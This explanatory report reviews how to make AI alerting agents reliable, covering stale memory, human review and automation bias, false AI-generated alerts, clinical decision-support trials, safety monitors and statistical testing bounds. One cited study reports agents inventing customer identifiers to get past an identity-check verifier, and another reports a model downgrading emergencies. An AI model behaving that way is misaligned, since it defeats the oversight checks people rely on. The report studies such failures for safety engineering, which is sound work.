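| Show dates and other details with each memory | Raised accuracy in all four of Hu and Ramachandran's models, most in the two larger ones | A false date makes an old note more persuasive |
| Have software resolve the conflict first | Brought all four of those models close to perfect accuracy | The software may choose the wrong value |
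| Overwrite old values | Put the current fact first 97% of the time in Murshed's test | The agent loses the history it needs for a baseline |
| Remove earlier turns | Reduced self-conditioning in Sinha and colleagues' test | The agent can no longer see a trend |
| Ask the model to check its own answers | Did not fully remove self-conditioning in the same test | The model may repeat its error |

To overwrite an old entry, a system must recognise that the new one concerns the same thing. When later entries in Murshed's test used short names, such as "Ebrard" for "Marcelo Ebrard", the success rate of exact matching fell from 97% to 17%. A site can avoid this by giving each sensor a fixed identifier. It should keep old readings in a separate log, where they remain available without being confused with the current value.

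Training has helped small models. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) trained models with 3 to 14 billion parameters to respond to information spread across a conversation as they would if it all came in one message. The models regained 92 to 100% of their single-message performance. Nam and colleagues trained models on conversations with planted errors, which made them better at ignoring such errors but not reliably better at correcting their own errors over several attempts.

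Starting each check with a fresh context is the simplest protection against the agent's own earlier mistakes, because previous messages cannot influence the new alert unless a summary or memory brings them back. Code can still supply the last few hours of readings with their times, so the agent sees a rise from 20 to 45 ppm without seeing what it concluded at each step.

Dropping old text may do little harm when the agent can look the information up again. *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) tested an agent that worked with simulated apps and found that discarding most of the earlier history was competitive with summarising it. However, a live sensor returns only its current value, so the agent can consult past readings only if the site logs them.

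The evidence for storing readings separately from conclusions is mainly indirect and shows that unsupported summary entries and unconfirmed memories can do damage. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* proposes a related filter, in which a model compares each summary entry with the original record and deletes any that the record doesn't support. For the boiler room, the stored record could hold the reading, its time, the sensor's serial number and the result of any inspection. It would leave out "Sensor A is unreliable" unless someone had tested the sensor.

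None of these experiments tested fixed expiry dates. An expiry date suits a gas reading, which loses its value within minutes, but it could remove a warning that sensor B is stuck before anyone has fixed B. A note about a fault should expire when someone repairs or replaces the sensor. For replacements, software can enforce this by tying the note to the sensor's serial number and leaving it out of the context once the number changes. If a technician swaps the sensor without recording the new number, the old note will still be in the context at the next alarm.

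## People as the last check

Some ungrounded alerts will get past every safeguard in the software, and many organisations rely on a person to stop them. In the boiler room, a shift supervisor might have to approve each message before it goes out. Suppose the agent drafts "Level: none. Sensor B confirms there is no danger." To catch the error, the supervisor needs the evidence behind the draft, time to check it and some reason to doubt it.

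### What a reviewer needs

A supervisor who sees only the draft can judge whether it is clear and plausible, but not whether it is grounded. Showing the reading "Sensor A: 180 ppm" beside the draft makes the error obvious. People without that evidence can agree with one another and still be wrong, as Gurram's annotators sometimes were.

Reviewing 10,000 security alerts at one minute each would take about 167 hours, or 21 eight-hour shifts. For a gas leak, the delay matters more than the workload. Home alarms certified to the US standard already wait ten minutes at 150 ppm before sounding, and a supervisor who took another ten to approve an evacuation would double the delay. Human approval, like a software veto, is therefore much safer for all-clears than for evacuations.

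It is hard to keep doubting an agent that is usually right. If 2% of drafts are ungrounded and the supervisor reviews one draft an hour, an ungrounded one appears about once every six eight-hour shifts. The other checks only confirm what the agent wrote, so the supervisor may stop making them.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's output instead of checking it. It can lead someone to act on a false alert, or to overlook a hazard because the system raised no alarm. Alarm fatigue is the opposite problem, in which people respond more slowly or not at all after many alarms that needed no action. Both can affect the same supervisor, who could approve an all-clear without looking at the readings and also ignore a "caution".

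### An intelligence report about a Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, a US intelligence report wrongly placed components of a nuclear weapons programme on a Chinese ship in the Middle East. CNN revealed the episode in September (Lillis and Cohen, 2026, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*).

The error began when an analyst at US Special Operations Command Pacific asked a chatbot to analyse the ship's manifest, according to Raw Story's *US military chaos as AI chatbot 'almost started a war'* (2026), which summarised CNN's account. The resulting report circulated across the military, and forces prepared to intercept the ship.

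Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) quotes CNN's description of what followed. Two sources said that armed personnel were preparing to board, and two said that military planes were in the air. Just before the operation, officials looked more closely at the report, learned that the analyst had used AI, found that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo, and called off the operation. One source said the report was "entirely false" and "almost started a war".

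This account rests on four anonymous sources. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) reports that CNN did not specify what the ship was carrying and that US Central Command did not immediately respond to a request for comment. Three Democratic senators then asked the defence secretary and the director of national intelligence to let inspectors general investigate. Their letter also cited reports that an AI targeting platform had relied on outdated geographical data in a US strike on Minab, Iran, which would be a case of a stale value. IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026) notes that the material the senators released does not independently establish either failure.

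### Crime alerts made from police radio

In July 2026, police in Waco, Texas, warned residents about a false alert from a crime-reporting app. KXXV's *Waco police warn residents about AI-generated crime alerts* reports that the police were using a back radio channel during a training exercise. Cierra Shipley, a police spokesperson, said the app merged this traffic with that of the main channel and reported that an officer had been injured in a shooting. KXXV does not name the app, and the explanation comes only from the police.

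The same thing had happened in Frederick, Colorado, that January. An app misinterpreted radio traffic from a firefighting exercise and told residents about a "commercial blaze" downtown, according to Fire and Safety Journal Americas' *AI-generated alerts in Colorado apps reported inaccurate fire and shooting incidents* (2026). Code can filter out the weather service's test messages by their status field, but voice traffic has no such field, so an app may have no way to tell a simulated fire from a real one.

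Other false alerts came from misheard or misplaced words:

- The app CrimeRadar transcribed "show me out at" as "shooting at" and sent an alert about a school. The company admitted the error, according to Audacy's *AI system erroneously sends school shooter message terrifying parents and kids*.
- Police in Bend, Oregon, said that an app had turned "Shop with a Cop", a holiday event for children, into "shot with a cop", as Futurism's *Radio Slop* recounts.
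- CrimeRadar reported that a 17-year-old had been shot in downtown Columbia, Missouri. Police there said it had transcribed dispatches from other counties, according to ABC17 News' *Columbia Police Department warns of AI dangers following false shooting report* (2025).

In the Columbia case, the alert attributed a report from one place to a different place, which is a context mismatch. A reviewer who could see which county's channel the audio came from would have had a good chance of catching the error.

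Some apps have little or no human review before an alert goes out. According to Futurism, the news site 404 Media found that the app Citizen was sending AI-written alerts without human review. Firehouse's *AI-Powered Alert Apps Issue Inaccurate Incident Notifications in CO* reports that Nextdoor, a neighbourhood app that sent a false alert based on an old online post, said it adds human oversight "as needed". The people who receive the alerts then have to catch the errors. CrimeRadar corrected the school alert after users flagged it as false, but families had already seen it.

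A phone call can be enough to identify a false alert when someone knows whom to ask. In Orange, Massachusetts, an app misheard the name of a person at Town Hall as "shooter at Town Hall", and its summary spread on social media. A dispatcher in neighbouring Athol told the Athol police chief, who called the Orange chief. The Orange chief had made the original radio call and knew there was no shooting, according to the Athol Daily News.

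### A hurricane graphic in Alabama

A county emergency manager published the inaccurate graphic of Hurricane Isaias that Bittle described in October 2026. The manager wanted to draw attention to a possible "sting jet", a narrow band of very strong wind. A meteorologist noticed the graphic was wrong and called Laura Myers, who directs the Center for Advanced Public Safety at the University of Alabama. Myers told Grist, the magazine Bittle writes for, so the account is second-hand. It does not establish what the manager asked the chatbot for or whether the chatbot had any forecast data.

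Myers said the chatbot "did what he wanted it to do". The manager wanted people to take the risk seriously, and a dramatic graphic served that purpose whether or not it was accurate, which may have weakened any reason to doubt it. Emergency managers turn to chatbots partly because many managers write alerts in jargon or leave out information the public needs. A chatbot can help with both problems, but clearer wording does not make a forecast more accurate.

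The three incidents failed at different points:

| | Chinese ship | Waco exercise | Alabama graphic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | No reported fault in the manifest | Genuine radio traffic, but from an exercise | Unknown |
| Model or software | Misidentified the cargo | Merged two channels | Produced inaccurate meteorology |
| Wording | Officials learned of the AI's role only when they investigated | Presented a simulated injury as real | Showed a false forecast as a finished graphic |
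| Review | The analyst missed the error; officials caught it just before the operation | No reported check before release | The manager missed the error; a meteorologist noticed it after publication |

In the ship case, each person who passed the report on may have assumed that someone earlier had checked it. A note that a chatbot had identified the cargo, with the relevant line of the manifest beside it, would have given every reader a reason to doubt the identification and a way to check it.

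### How much people trust what a model writes

The available evidence on automation bias in safety alerts is mostly indirect, and none of these incidents proves that it occurred. The analyst may have had too little time, and the emergency manager may not have been trained to spot the error. To measure the bias, researchers would have to plant known errors in draft alerts and compare reviewers who see a model's verdict with reviewers who see only the data.

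One concern is that fluent text is persuasive. Researchers at the University of Texas found that people often judged emergency messages written by AI more credible than those written by humans, according to Texas Connect (2025). This helps when the message is right, but the wording of a wrong message gives the reader no reason to check it. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* similarly warns that AI in sensors and intelligence systems could give leaders making nuclear decisions false confidence in their picture of events, though it does not measure this effect.

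The best field evidence, which comes from medicine, shows a different problem. People often disregard a model's warnings, even good ones.

### Warning clinicians in Nairobi

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes a study of AI Consult at Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya. Most of Penda's patients see clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a one-year internship. AI Consult uses a model to check clinicians' work as they enter it in the patient's record. Because the model reviews the clinician, the study provides direct evidence about how people respond to warnings, but only indirect evidence about how well they would review a model's alerts.

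Each time a clinician finishes an important field, such as the diagnosis, software sends the record so far to OpenAI's GPT-4o. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action. Green means no concern and appears as a tick. Yellow marks advice that the clinician may open or ignore. Red opens a window that the clinician has to acknowledge before continuing, but the clinician still makes the final decision.

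Penda randomly gave half the clinicians at each of 15 clinics access to the tool. The study covered nearly 40,000 visits between January and April 2025. A panel of 108 doctors, who did not know which clinicians had the tool, rated a random sample of 5,666 visits. The results for the main period, from March, were:

| Type of error | Reduction with the tool | 95% confidence interval | Visits per error avoided |
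|---|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 32% | 22–41% | 11 |
| Choice of tests | 10% | 1–19% | 28 |
| Diagnosis | 16% | 7–24% | 18 |
| Treatment | 13% | 7–18% | 14 |

The reductions are relative. For treatment, the figures imply that the doctors found errors in about 57% of visits without the tool and 49% with it. The doctors agreed only modestly on what counted as an error, so the exact rates are uncertain. OpenAI paid for the study and took part in the analysis.

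The tool's colours matched the doctors' judgement for diagnosis, where the doctors found errors in 46% of visits that ended with a red warning, 35% with yellow and 21% with green. For the choice of tests, the error rate was about 30% whatever the colour. For treatment, a third of the visits that ended with green still contained an error. A clinician who took green as proof that there were no errors would have missed many mistakes.

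### Why clinicians ignored good warnings

Korom and colleagues tracked the share of visits in which the last warning in any category was still red. For clinicians without the tool, the software ran in "shadow mode", logging the model's responses without displaying them, so the researchers could calculate the same share for both groups. At the start, it was 35 to 40% in each. Showing clinicians the warnings had made little difference, although Penda reviewed the red warnings and found them generally good.

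Some of the causes were practical. When many clinicians used the tool at once, answers arrived too late to be useful, so engineers reduced the average response time to under three seconds. In an earlier design, the check ran when the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory. By then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient, and changing it was awkward. Penda valued speed more than extra accuracy, so it chose GPT-4o over slower reasoning models.

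Other causes were social, so Penda had respected colleagues explain the tool, coached people individually, and told clinicians how their rate of unresolved warnings compared with their peers'. After these changes, 20% of visits in the tool group ended in red, compared with 40% in the other group. During the first month, before the coaching, the reductions in diagnostic and treatment errors were small enough to be due to chance. The coaching and the faster software came at about the same time, so the study cannot separate their effects.

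Clinicians also learned from the warnings. The share of visits in which the first response was red fell from 45% to 35% in the tool group but stayed at 45 to 50% in the other group. However, the clinicians who left the most warnings unresolved got worse again towards the end, so the average can improve even if a few people have stopped paying attention.

### A trial with patient outcomes

Fewer recorded errors may not mean healthier patients. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomised 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics and enrolled 9,691 patients in a trial published in 2026 as *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days.

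Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the tool group and 2.0% in the control group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The trial therefore did not show that the tool helped patients, although a small benefit remains possible and a large one is unlikely. Detecting a modest effect on deaths and hospital admissions would take more than 100,000 patients.

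The tool did improve the written record. Expert reviewers were more likely to find the diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate in the tool group. Penda's existing quality programme may also have left patients less room to benefit than at a weaker clinic.

A panel of experts examined 1,000 red warnings and the clinicians' responses:

| | Share of 1,000 warnings |
|---|---|
| Advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate | 91.8% |
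| Advice neutral | 4.0% |
| Advice somewhat or clearly unsafe or inappropriate | 4.2% |
| Clinician followed it fully | 19.5% |
| Clinician followed it in part | 57.3% |
| Clinician did not follow it | 23.2% |

The panel judged the clinician's decision to follow or ignore the advice unjustified in 71.6% of cases. At least 484 of these unjustified decisions came from clinicians who had followed some or all of the advice, because clinicians ignored it in only 232 cases. Many of them probably accepted one suggestion but left out another that was needed. An alert with two instructions, such as leaving the room and shutting off the boiler, could fail in the same way if the recipient follows only one.

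Unlike the 2025 rollout, the trial used no extra incentives or enforcement to encourage clinicians to act on the warnings, so it is probably the better guide to what happens when an organisation installs a tool and does little else.

There appear to be no comparable trials of language-model alerts in hospital monitoring or security triage. Sentinel's developers compared its decisions with clinicians' judgements, which measures agreement rather than patient outcomes. Google reports that its security agent has handled more than 5 million alerts, but this only shows how much customers use it. Neither result shows how often people caught the agent's mistakes.

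### False alarms and the "cry wolf" effect

Korom and colleagues describe alarm fatigue as a constant design problem. In live testing, too low a threshold immediately produced too many warnings, which may lead clinicians to start ignoring them. Early versions often flagged gaps in the patient's history. Those warnings were reasonable, but acting on all of them would have changed too much about how Penda's clinicians document a history, so Penda chose a more lenient threshold. Because of a fault, acknowledging a red warning triggered another check of a half-written note, which could produce another red warning. Penda reserved pop-ups for the most serious problems and moved lesser ones to yellow warnings.

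False alarms cannot fully explain why people ignore warnings. In the trial, experts judged 92% of red warnings safe and appropriate, yet clinicians disregarded almost a quarter of all red warnings. Poor timing, habit and workload can cause people to disregard a system that is nearly always right.

Evidence from public warnings is mixed. In Carnation, Washington, a dam siren has repeatedly sounded by mistake. One resident, Becker, told Nautilus that she would now wait to find out whether an alarm was real, because "I just don't trust it anymore". But she said she would still feel a rush of panic, so she would not ignore the siren. This is one person's prediction about herself, and the survey of residents of the southeastern United States that Fadurudeen cites suggests the opposite.

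Both results may be right, because the settings differ. A siren warns of one danger in one town, where residents remember the last mistake. Weather warnings cover many hazards over a large area, and people can often see the storm. Staff in the boiler room could not see or smell a leak, so they would have to judge an alarm by its past accuracy alone.

Even a small effect matters to the decision to alert. Suppose each false alarm lowers the chance that staff respond to the next real leak by one percentage point, and that an ignored alarm is as harmful as a miss. If a miss costs 1,000 times as much as a false alarm, or M = 1,000F, the lost trust adds

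0.01 × 1,000F = 10F

to the cost of each false alarm. The total is 11F, and the threshold for alerting rises from about 0.1% to

11F / (11F + 1,000F) ≈ 1.1%.

A single high reading, which implies a 9% chance of a leak, would still justify an alert. If sensor A reads high and sensor B reads low, the chance of a leak is 0.2%, assuming both sensors work. That would no longer justify an alert, although the site's 50 ppm rule would still require one. This reasoning depends on the one-point figure, which a site would have to measure with its own staff.

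### What incident reports cannot show

News reports of false alerts give no error rate, because nobody counts the correct alerts. Suppose ten false alerts from an app make the news in a year. Those ten are 1% of the total if the app sent 1,000 alerts, but 0.001% if it sent a million. The true rate is higher if other false alerts went unnoticed.

Public incident reports also probably overrepresent false alarms compared with false reassurance. A false report of a shooting alarms many people, and police can easily disprove it. A message that wrongly describes conditions as calm may attract no attention unless someone is hurt, and even then investigators may not connect the injury with the message.

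Successes are just as easy to miss. Michigan Public (2026) reports that Njeri, a Penda clinical officer, credits AI Consult with helping her find an infant's heart defect. "That's something I would have missed on any other day," she said. The case became known because a reporter asked about the tool. A single story like this is a poor measure of benefit, just as the Waco alert is a poor measure of harm.

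Reports also rarely include enough detail to identify the cause. Without the ship's manifest, the analyst's question and the chatbot's full reply, outsiders can't tell whether the model invented the material, misread a real entry, or gave a hedged answer that the analyst turned into a firm one. Each cause needs a different fix.

Penda's shadow mode avoids much of this problem because it records every response, including those that no clinician sees. A site could log its agent's alerts in the same way and compare them with an independent record of hazards. The comparison would show misses and correct alerts as well as the false alarms that people complain about.

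## Rules outside the model and how much testing a safety claim needs

A supervisor who trusts the agent can still approve a bad all-clear. A site can avoid depending on either of them by using ordinary code to control when the siren sounds and by restricting what the model may change.

### A fixed threshold that the model only explains

In the simplest design, a short program reads both sensors and sounds the siren whenever either one reaches 50 ppm. The model receives the readings afterwards and writes an explanation. Nothing it writes can start or stop the siren, so a reading of 180 ppm from sensor A triggers an evacuation even if the model writes that the sensor is faulty.

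The siren repeats the sensors' errors. In the earlier example, one sensor gave 999 false alarms and missed 2 leaks in 100,000 checks. The design also misses hazards that no rule describes, such as a rise from 20 to 45 ppm in an hour or a technician's message about a headache near the boiler. The programmer also has to decide how the code handles a failed query, because storing a timeout as zero would make a dead sensor indistinguishable from clean air.

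The model's explanation can still do harm, because some staff may stay inside if their phones show "Sensor A may be faulty again" while the siren sounds. A safer first message is a fixed text with the raw readings, and the explanation can follow once people are outside.

A language model may add little to a rule engine. *Design and Evaluation of a Controlled Post-Alert Incident Orchestration and Response Subsystem* (2026) describes a rule engine for security incidents with a local language model behind it. Calling the model for every alert caused long delays and did not improve the automatic measures of validity. The software's guardrails had to intervene every time. The test cases came with structured evidence and prepared reference records, which favours rules. A model may be more useful when the alert is unfamiliar or the evidence is scattered.

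### Letting the model raise the level but not lower it

A raise-only design gives the model some influence. The code computes one level from the readings, the model proposes another, and the site uses

final level = the more severe of the two.

The model can then never suppress an alarm that the rule has triggered, but it can add false alarms. Whether the extra leaks it catches justify them depends on numbers the site has to measure. Suppose that in 100,000 checks the model catches one of the two leaks the sensor misses, but also raises an alarm in 1% of the 98,901 checks where there is no leak and the sensor raises no alarm, adding about 989 false alarms. If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the benefit of catching that one leak barely exceeds the harm from the added false alarms.

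The case for forbidding reductions is that nobody may notice a wrong one. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* notes that a closed alert may receive no further review, while a wrongly escalated one takes up some of an analyst's attention. In *IyawoBench v2.0* (2026), a test of medical triage in Nigerian primary care, Llama 3.1 8B downgraded 77 of 100 emergencies from "refer now" to "refer today", which would have told those patients to come back within 24 hours. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 3.3 70B downgraded none. An earlier, looser metric gave all three models a perfect score because it counted an error only when a model would have treated an emergency on the spot. A raise-only design would have prevented the 77 downgrades only where a fixed rule already recognised the emergency.

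Some sites need the model to dismiss alerts because analysts cannot read them all. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, tested limits on such dismissals in a simulated company network. Without limits, a language model removed 90% of the false positives it saw but also kept every alert about 31 to 44% of the attacks from reaching an analyst. Canale then added a fixed policy that sent alerts with a risk score of 0.9 or more straight to analysts and let the model close a lower-scoring alert only if it reported at least 90% confidence.

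Under this policy, 80% of the detected attacks reached analysts regardless of the model's output. In three simulated worlds, the other 25 depended on the model's output, which erased none of them. In three fresh worlds, it erased four. The complete system found 61% of all attacks in the first three worlds and 57% in the fresh ones, but only 17% when the attacks were of types Canale had left out of the tuning. Limiting the model's effect on alerts therefore does not make up for detectors and rules tuned to other hazards.

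### Handing control to simpler code

Engineers use a method called runtime assurance for controllers that are too complex to verify, for example in aircraft. A monitor watches the complex controller, and a simple, well-tested controller takes over when the monitor trips. In the boiler room, the monitor could trip when the agent takes more than 30 seconds, leaves out a field or sets a level that contradicts a reading. The fixed-threshold code would then set the level and call the supervisor.

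This works only if the monitor trips in time and the fallback is safe. Leaving a boiler room is almost always safe, so the fallback there is easy to choose. Weather is harder because people should shelter low in a tornado but move to higher ground in a flash flood, so no single message suits both. The monitor also has no way to recognise some errors, such as a well-formed but invented ventilation status.

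*Look Before You Leap* (2026), on checking an agent's commands before they run, accepts that a verifier will sometimes refuse valid actions. It treats these refusals as recoverable because the agent can try again. A refused evacuation alert may not be recoverable, so a refusal has to trigger the fallback alarm.

The designs differ most in the cases that no one planned for:

| Situation | Fixed threshold | Raise-only | Takeover by simple code |
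|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor A reads 180 ppm, model chooses "none" | Siren sounds | Siren sounds | Siren sounds if the monitor compares the level with the readings |
| Sensor A rises from 20 to 45 ppm | No alarm | Alarm if the model raises the level | Alarm if the model raises the level |
| Both sensors are stuck at 4 ppm | No alarm | No alarm, unless the model has other evidence | No alarm, unless the model has other evidence |
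| Model invents a leak | No effect on the siren | False alarm | False alarm, unless the monitor trips |
| Model stops responding | Siren works, without an explanation | The rule's level stands | Simple code takes over |

### Predicting an unsafe state

A monitor that reacts only after a rule is broken may act too late. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that estimates how likely the agent is to stay safe. An expert chooses yes-or-no conditions, such as whether the stove is on and whether the agent is in the kitchen. Each combination of answers is a state. The software counts how often the agent moved from each state to every other state in past runs, and turns the counts into probabilities. It uses these to calculate the chance that the agent will never reach a state the expert has marked as unsafe, and intervenes when that chance falls below a threshold.

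They tested it on household tasks in a simulator, with GPT-4o-mini as the agent:

| Intervention | Unsafe runs | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop the agent when its chance of staying safe falls below 50% | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop the agent below 90% | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn the agent below 90% and let it continue | 14.1% | 47.7% |

The strictest setting prevented most unsafe runs, largely because it stopped the agent from doing most of its work. Warning the agent let it do much more of the work, but about one run in seven was still unsafe.

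The same method gave early warnings of traffic violations in a driving simulator, where the software was not a language model. At a threshold of 30%, it raised no false alarms on safe drives and warned 0.01 to 15.84 seconds before a violation. At 70%, the earliest warning came 38.66 seconds ahead, but the monitor also flagged every safe drive, so the extra time is of little use.

The probabilities have a formal error bound only with enough past runs. The household tasks would need between 530 and about 100,000 runs, but Wang and Wei used 30 per task. The bound also doesn't cover errors from a badly chosen set of states, because the method assumes that what happens next depends only on the current state. If the boiler room's states included only the gas level, 45 ppm and falling would look the same as 45 ppm and rising.

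### Abstaining at a measured error rate

An agent can also pass uncertain cases to a person or a fixed rule. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) describes a simple trigger for this, which trips the first time a safety score drops below a threshold. The difficulty is choosing a threshold with a known error rate.

Conformal prediction does this with past cases. It returns a set of answers that contains the right one at a chosen rate, such as 90%, in four steps:

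1. Collect cases with known answers, which the developers kept out of the model's training.
2. Score how badly the model's output fits the right answer in each case, for example as one minus the probability it gave that answer.
3. Set the threshold so that about 90% of the scores fall at or below it. With 99 cases, it is the 90th smallest score.
4. For a new case, return every answer whose score is at or below the threshold.

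The guarantee comes from ranking the new case's score with the 99 old ones. If the new case is of the same kind as the old ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. In the boiler room, the set might contain "caution" and "evacuate", and the site could act on the more severe level, while a set containing every level would be an abstention.

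Free text has too many possible answers for this. Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, therefore sample several answers to each question, have the model judge which ones agree, and keep the answer with the most matches. The system abstains if the number of matches is below a threshold λ. They choose the smallest λ for which

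n/(n + 1) × L(λ) + 1/(n + 1) ≤ α,

where n is the number of past cases, L(λ) is the share of them in which the system answers and is wrong, and α is the error rate they will tolerate. With 999 cases and a limit of 1%, the threshold may let through at most 9 wrong answers. The system will then answer wrongly in at most 1% of new cases, on average. As the paper acknowledges, agreement cannot reveal an error of which the model is completely sure. If such errors are common, the threshold has to rise until the system hardly ever answers.

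The 1% is a share of all cases, including those where the system abstains. A system that answered only 2% of cases could be wrong in half of its answers and still meet the limit. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models*, instead bound the share of given answers that are correct. Apart from a small correction, their bound is

(share of correct answers kept × accuracy without abstaining) / share of cases answered.

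If a model is right 60% of the time, answers half the cases and keeps 70% of its correct answers, the bound is 0.7 × 0.6 / 0.5 = 84%. The accuracy is estimated from past cases, so the bound is less certain when there are few of them. The paper's best method averaged 75% correct answers over six question sets, which is far too low for an all-clear.

Rare hazards cause a worse problem. If one check in 1,000 finds a leak, an agent that always answers "none" is wrong in only 0.1% of checks, so it would meet a 1% error limit while missing every leak. The site would have to calibrate on leaks separately, and at one check an hour, recording 99 leaks would take about 11 years.

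The guarantee also weakens when conditions change, because new cases then differ from those used for calibration. A new sensor, a colder winter or a change in how the site runs the model could cause this. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (Doula and Mühlhäuser, 2026) kept the questions and the eight small models the same and varied only the temperature and the numerical precision of the models' weights. In one test with a 90% target, the sets contained the right answer 90.2% of the time when the settings matched those used for calibration, but only 63.9% on average and 50.8% at worst when they differed. The drop was much smaller for other combinations of model and test, so a site cannot predict its own loss without measuring it.

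One remedy is to calibrate under every setting the site might use and keep the most cautious threshold. This preserves the guarantee for those settings but returns larger sets. *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (2025) proposes giving more weight to past cases that resemble the new one. This weighting came closer to the target when the subject of the questions changed, but it cannot help if no past case is similar.

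### What a proof covers

A proof has no error rate, but it covers only the rule as written and the data the software receives. Suppose an engineer proves that the siren sounds whenever a stored reading exceeds 50 ppm. The proof still holds if a sensor is stuck at 4 ppm in a room full of gas. It also holds at exactly 50 ppm, where the site's rule requires an alert but the proved rule does not.

Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, reviewed 38 studies on writing safety rules for agents, verifying plans against them and enforcing them. They consider writing the rules the main bottleneck. On one benchmark, GPT-4o translated plain task descriptions into a formal planning language. The syntax was valid in 96.1% of cases, but only 24.8% of the translations had the right meaning. The best specially trained model got the meaning right in 34.2% of cases. Newer models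 may do better. A checker with a wrong rule can report no violation for an unsafe plan. A boiler room needs only a few rules, so an engineer can write them by hand and test each one at its limits.

The survey rates monitoring during operation as the most mature form of enforcement, although this monitoring covers single actions or short sequences. Tools such as AGENT-C can guarantee that every call follows the written rules, but blocking bad actions does not ensure the agent does the right thing. *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested this on airline and shop tasks with two small open models. A verifier intercepted up to 94% of forbidden actions, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both correctly and within the rules. In many of the violations, the agents invented customer identifiers to get past an identity check. After a block, the agents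 completed the task in at most 21% of cases.

This is weak evidence against fixed rules. The verifier was the same language model with different instructions, and after three rejections the software let the last proposal through. The paper also describes the 94% as a share of actions in one place and of conversations in another. Dantas and colleagues give the finding their lowest rating for certainty, as they do for seven of the field's nine main claims. Their summary gives ProbGuard's completion rate as 80.4%, but the actual rate was 47.7%, which is 80.4% of the rate without monitoring.

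A blocked message from an alerting agent needs a replacement. If the model's third draft also fails, the site should send the prewritten text.

### How many clean cases a claim needs

What no one can prove, someone has to test. Suppose an agent handles n independent cases without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

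(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A claim of fewer than 1 failure in 10,000 therefore needs about 30,000 clean cases. A single failure raises the requirement to about 47,000.

Most results on alerting agents fall far short of this. Fadurudeen's 66 weather replies contained no false reassurance, which puts an upper bound of about 4.5% on the false-reassurance rate, or 5.5% with the two-sided interval used earlier. The two models that downgraded none of 100 emergencies could still have a true downgrade rate of 3%. The bound for the 25 attacks in Canale's first three worlds is about 11%, which makes the four erasures in the fresh worlds less surprising.

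Industry already has targets to compare these figures with. IEC 61508, the international standard for electronic safety systems, defines four safety integrity levels (SILs). For a safety function that people need no more than once a year, each level sets a limit on how often it may fail when needed:

| Failure rate must be below | Level | Clean cases needed to show it by testing alone |
|---|---|---|
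| 1 in 10 | SIL 1 | 30 |
| 1 in 100 | SIL 2 | 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | SIL 3 | 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | SIL 4 | 30,000 |

The boiler room in the example has about nine leaks a year, so the standard would apply limits per hour instead. SIL 1 then allows fewer than one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours. Showing that by testing alone would take 300,000 hours, or 34 years, without a failure. The standard's numerical limits mainly concern random hardware faults. For software errors, it prescribes methods of design, review and testing instead of a long run without failures, so a clean record on 30,000 prompts would not be enough to certify an agent.

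The test cases also have to match the claim. A claim about missed leaks needs 30,000 leaks, which the boiler room would take about 3,400 years to produce. A developer can simulate them, but the bound then applies only to simulated leaks. Repeating one scenario 30,000 times gives little evidence about other scenarios, and the count has to restart whenever the model or prompt changes.

Fixed rules are much easier to assess than a language model because engineers can calculate their failure rate from the parts, and no comparable calculation exists for a language model. For example, if two sensors each miss 2% of leaks and either one can trigger the siren, both miss only 0.04% of leaks, provided their errors are independent. If a shared power fault disables both during 1% of leaks, the figure rises to about 1%, so the engineer knows to fix the power supply.

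### A moratorium or bounded use

Cummings's 2025 NeurIPS position paper, *Prohibiting Generative AI in any Form of Weapon Control*, concludes that generative AI should not be used in weapons until developers can reliably predict its hallucinations and test it in realistic facilities. The paper extends this to every safety-critical system, defined as one that could directly or indirectly injure or kill someone. That definition includes alerting agents, and arguably even agents that only explain an alarm.

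Cummings argues that hazards involve uncertainty, which models handle poorly, and that hallucinations add more of it. Human supervision is not enough, in Cummings's view, because a lot of false information under time pressure encourages automation bias. Cummings compares this to self-driving cars, where braking for objects that were not there caused about twice as many crashes as failing to detect real ones. Military drones were also developed for 30 years before deployment, whereas generative AI reached the market in about six.

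Much of the paper's evidence on reasoning comes from GPT-4, so it is a poor guide to the abilities of models in late 2026. The demand for predictability is still relevant, because newer models still output claims in which they have low confidence, and nobody can list in advance the inputs that will lead them to do so.

Cummings also presents the opposing case, that developers cannot find some failures without real-world use. Nobody knew how common false braking was until cars were on the road. In response, the paper proposes a national research programme on predicting hallucinations, and test ranges where developers can expose systems to rare conditions in a controlled way.

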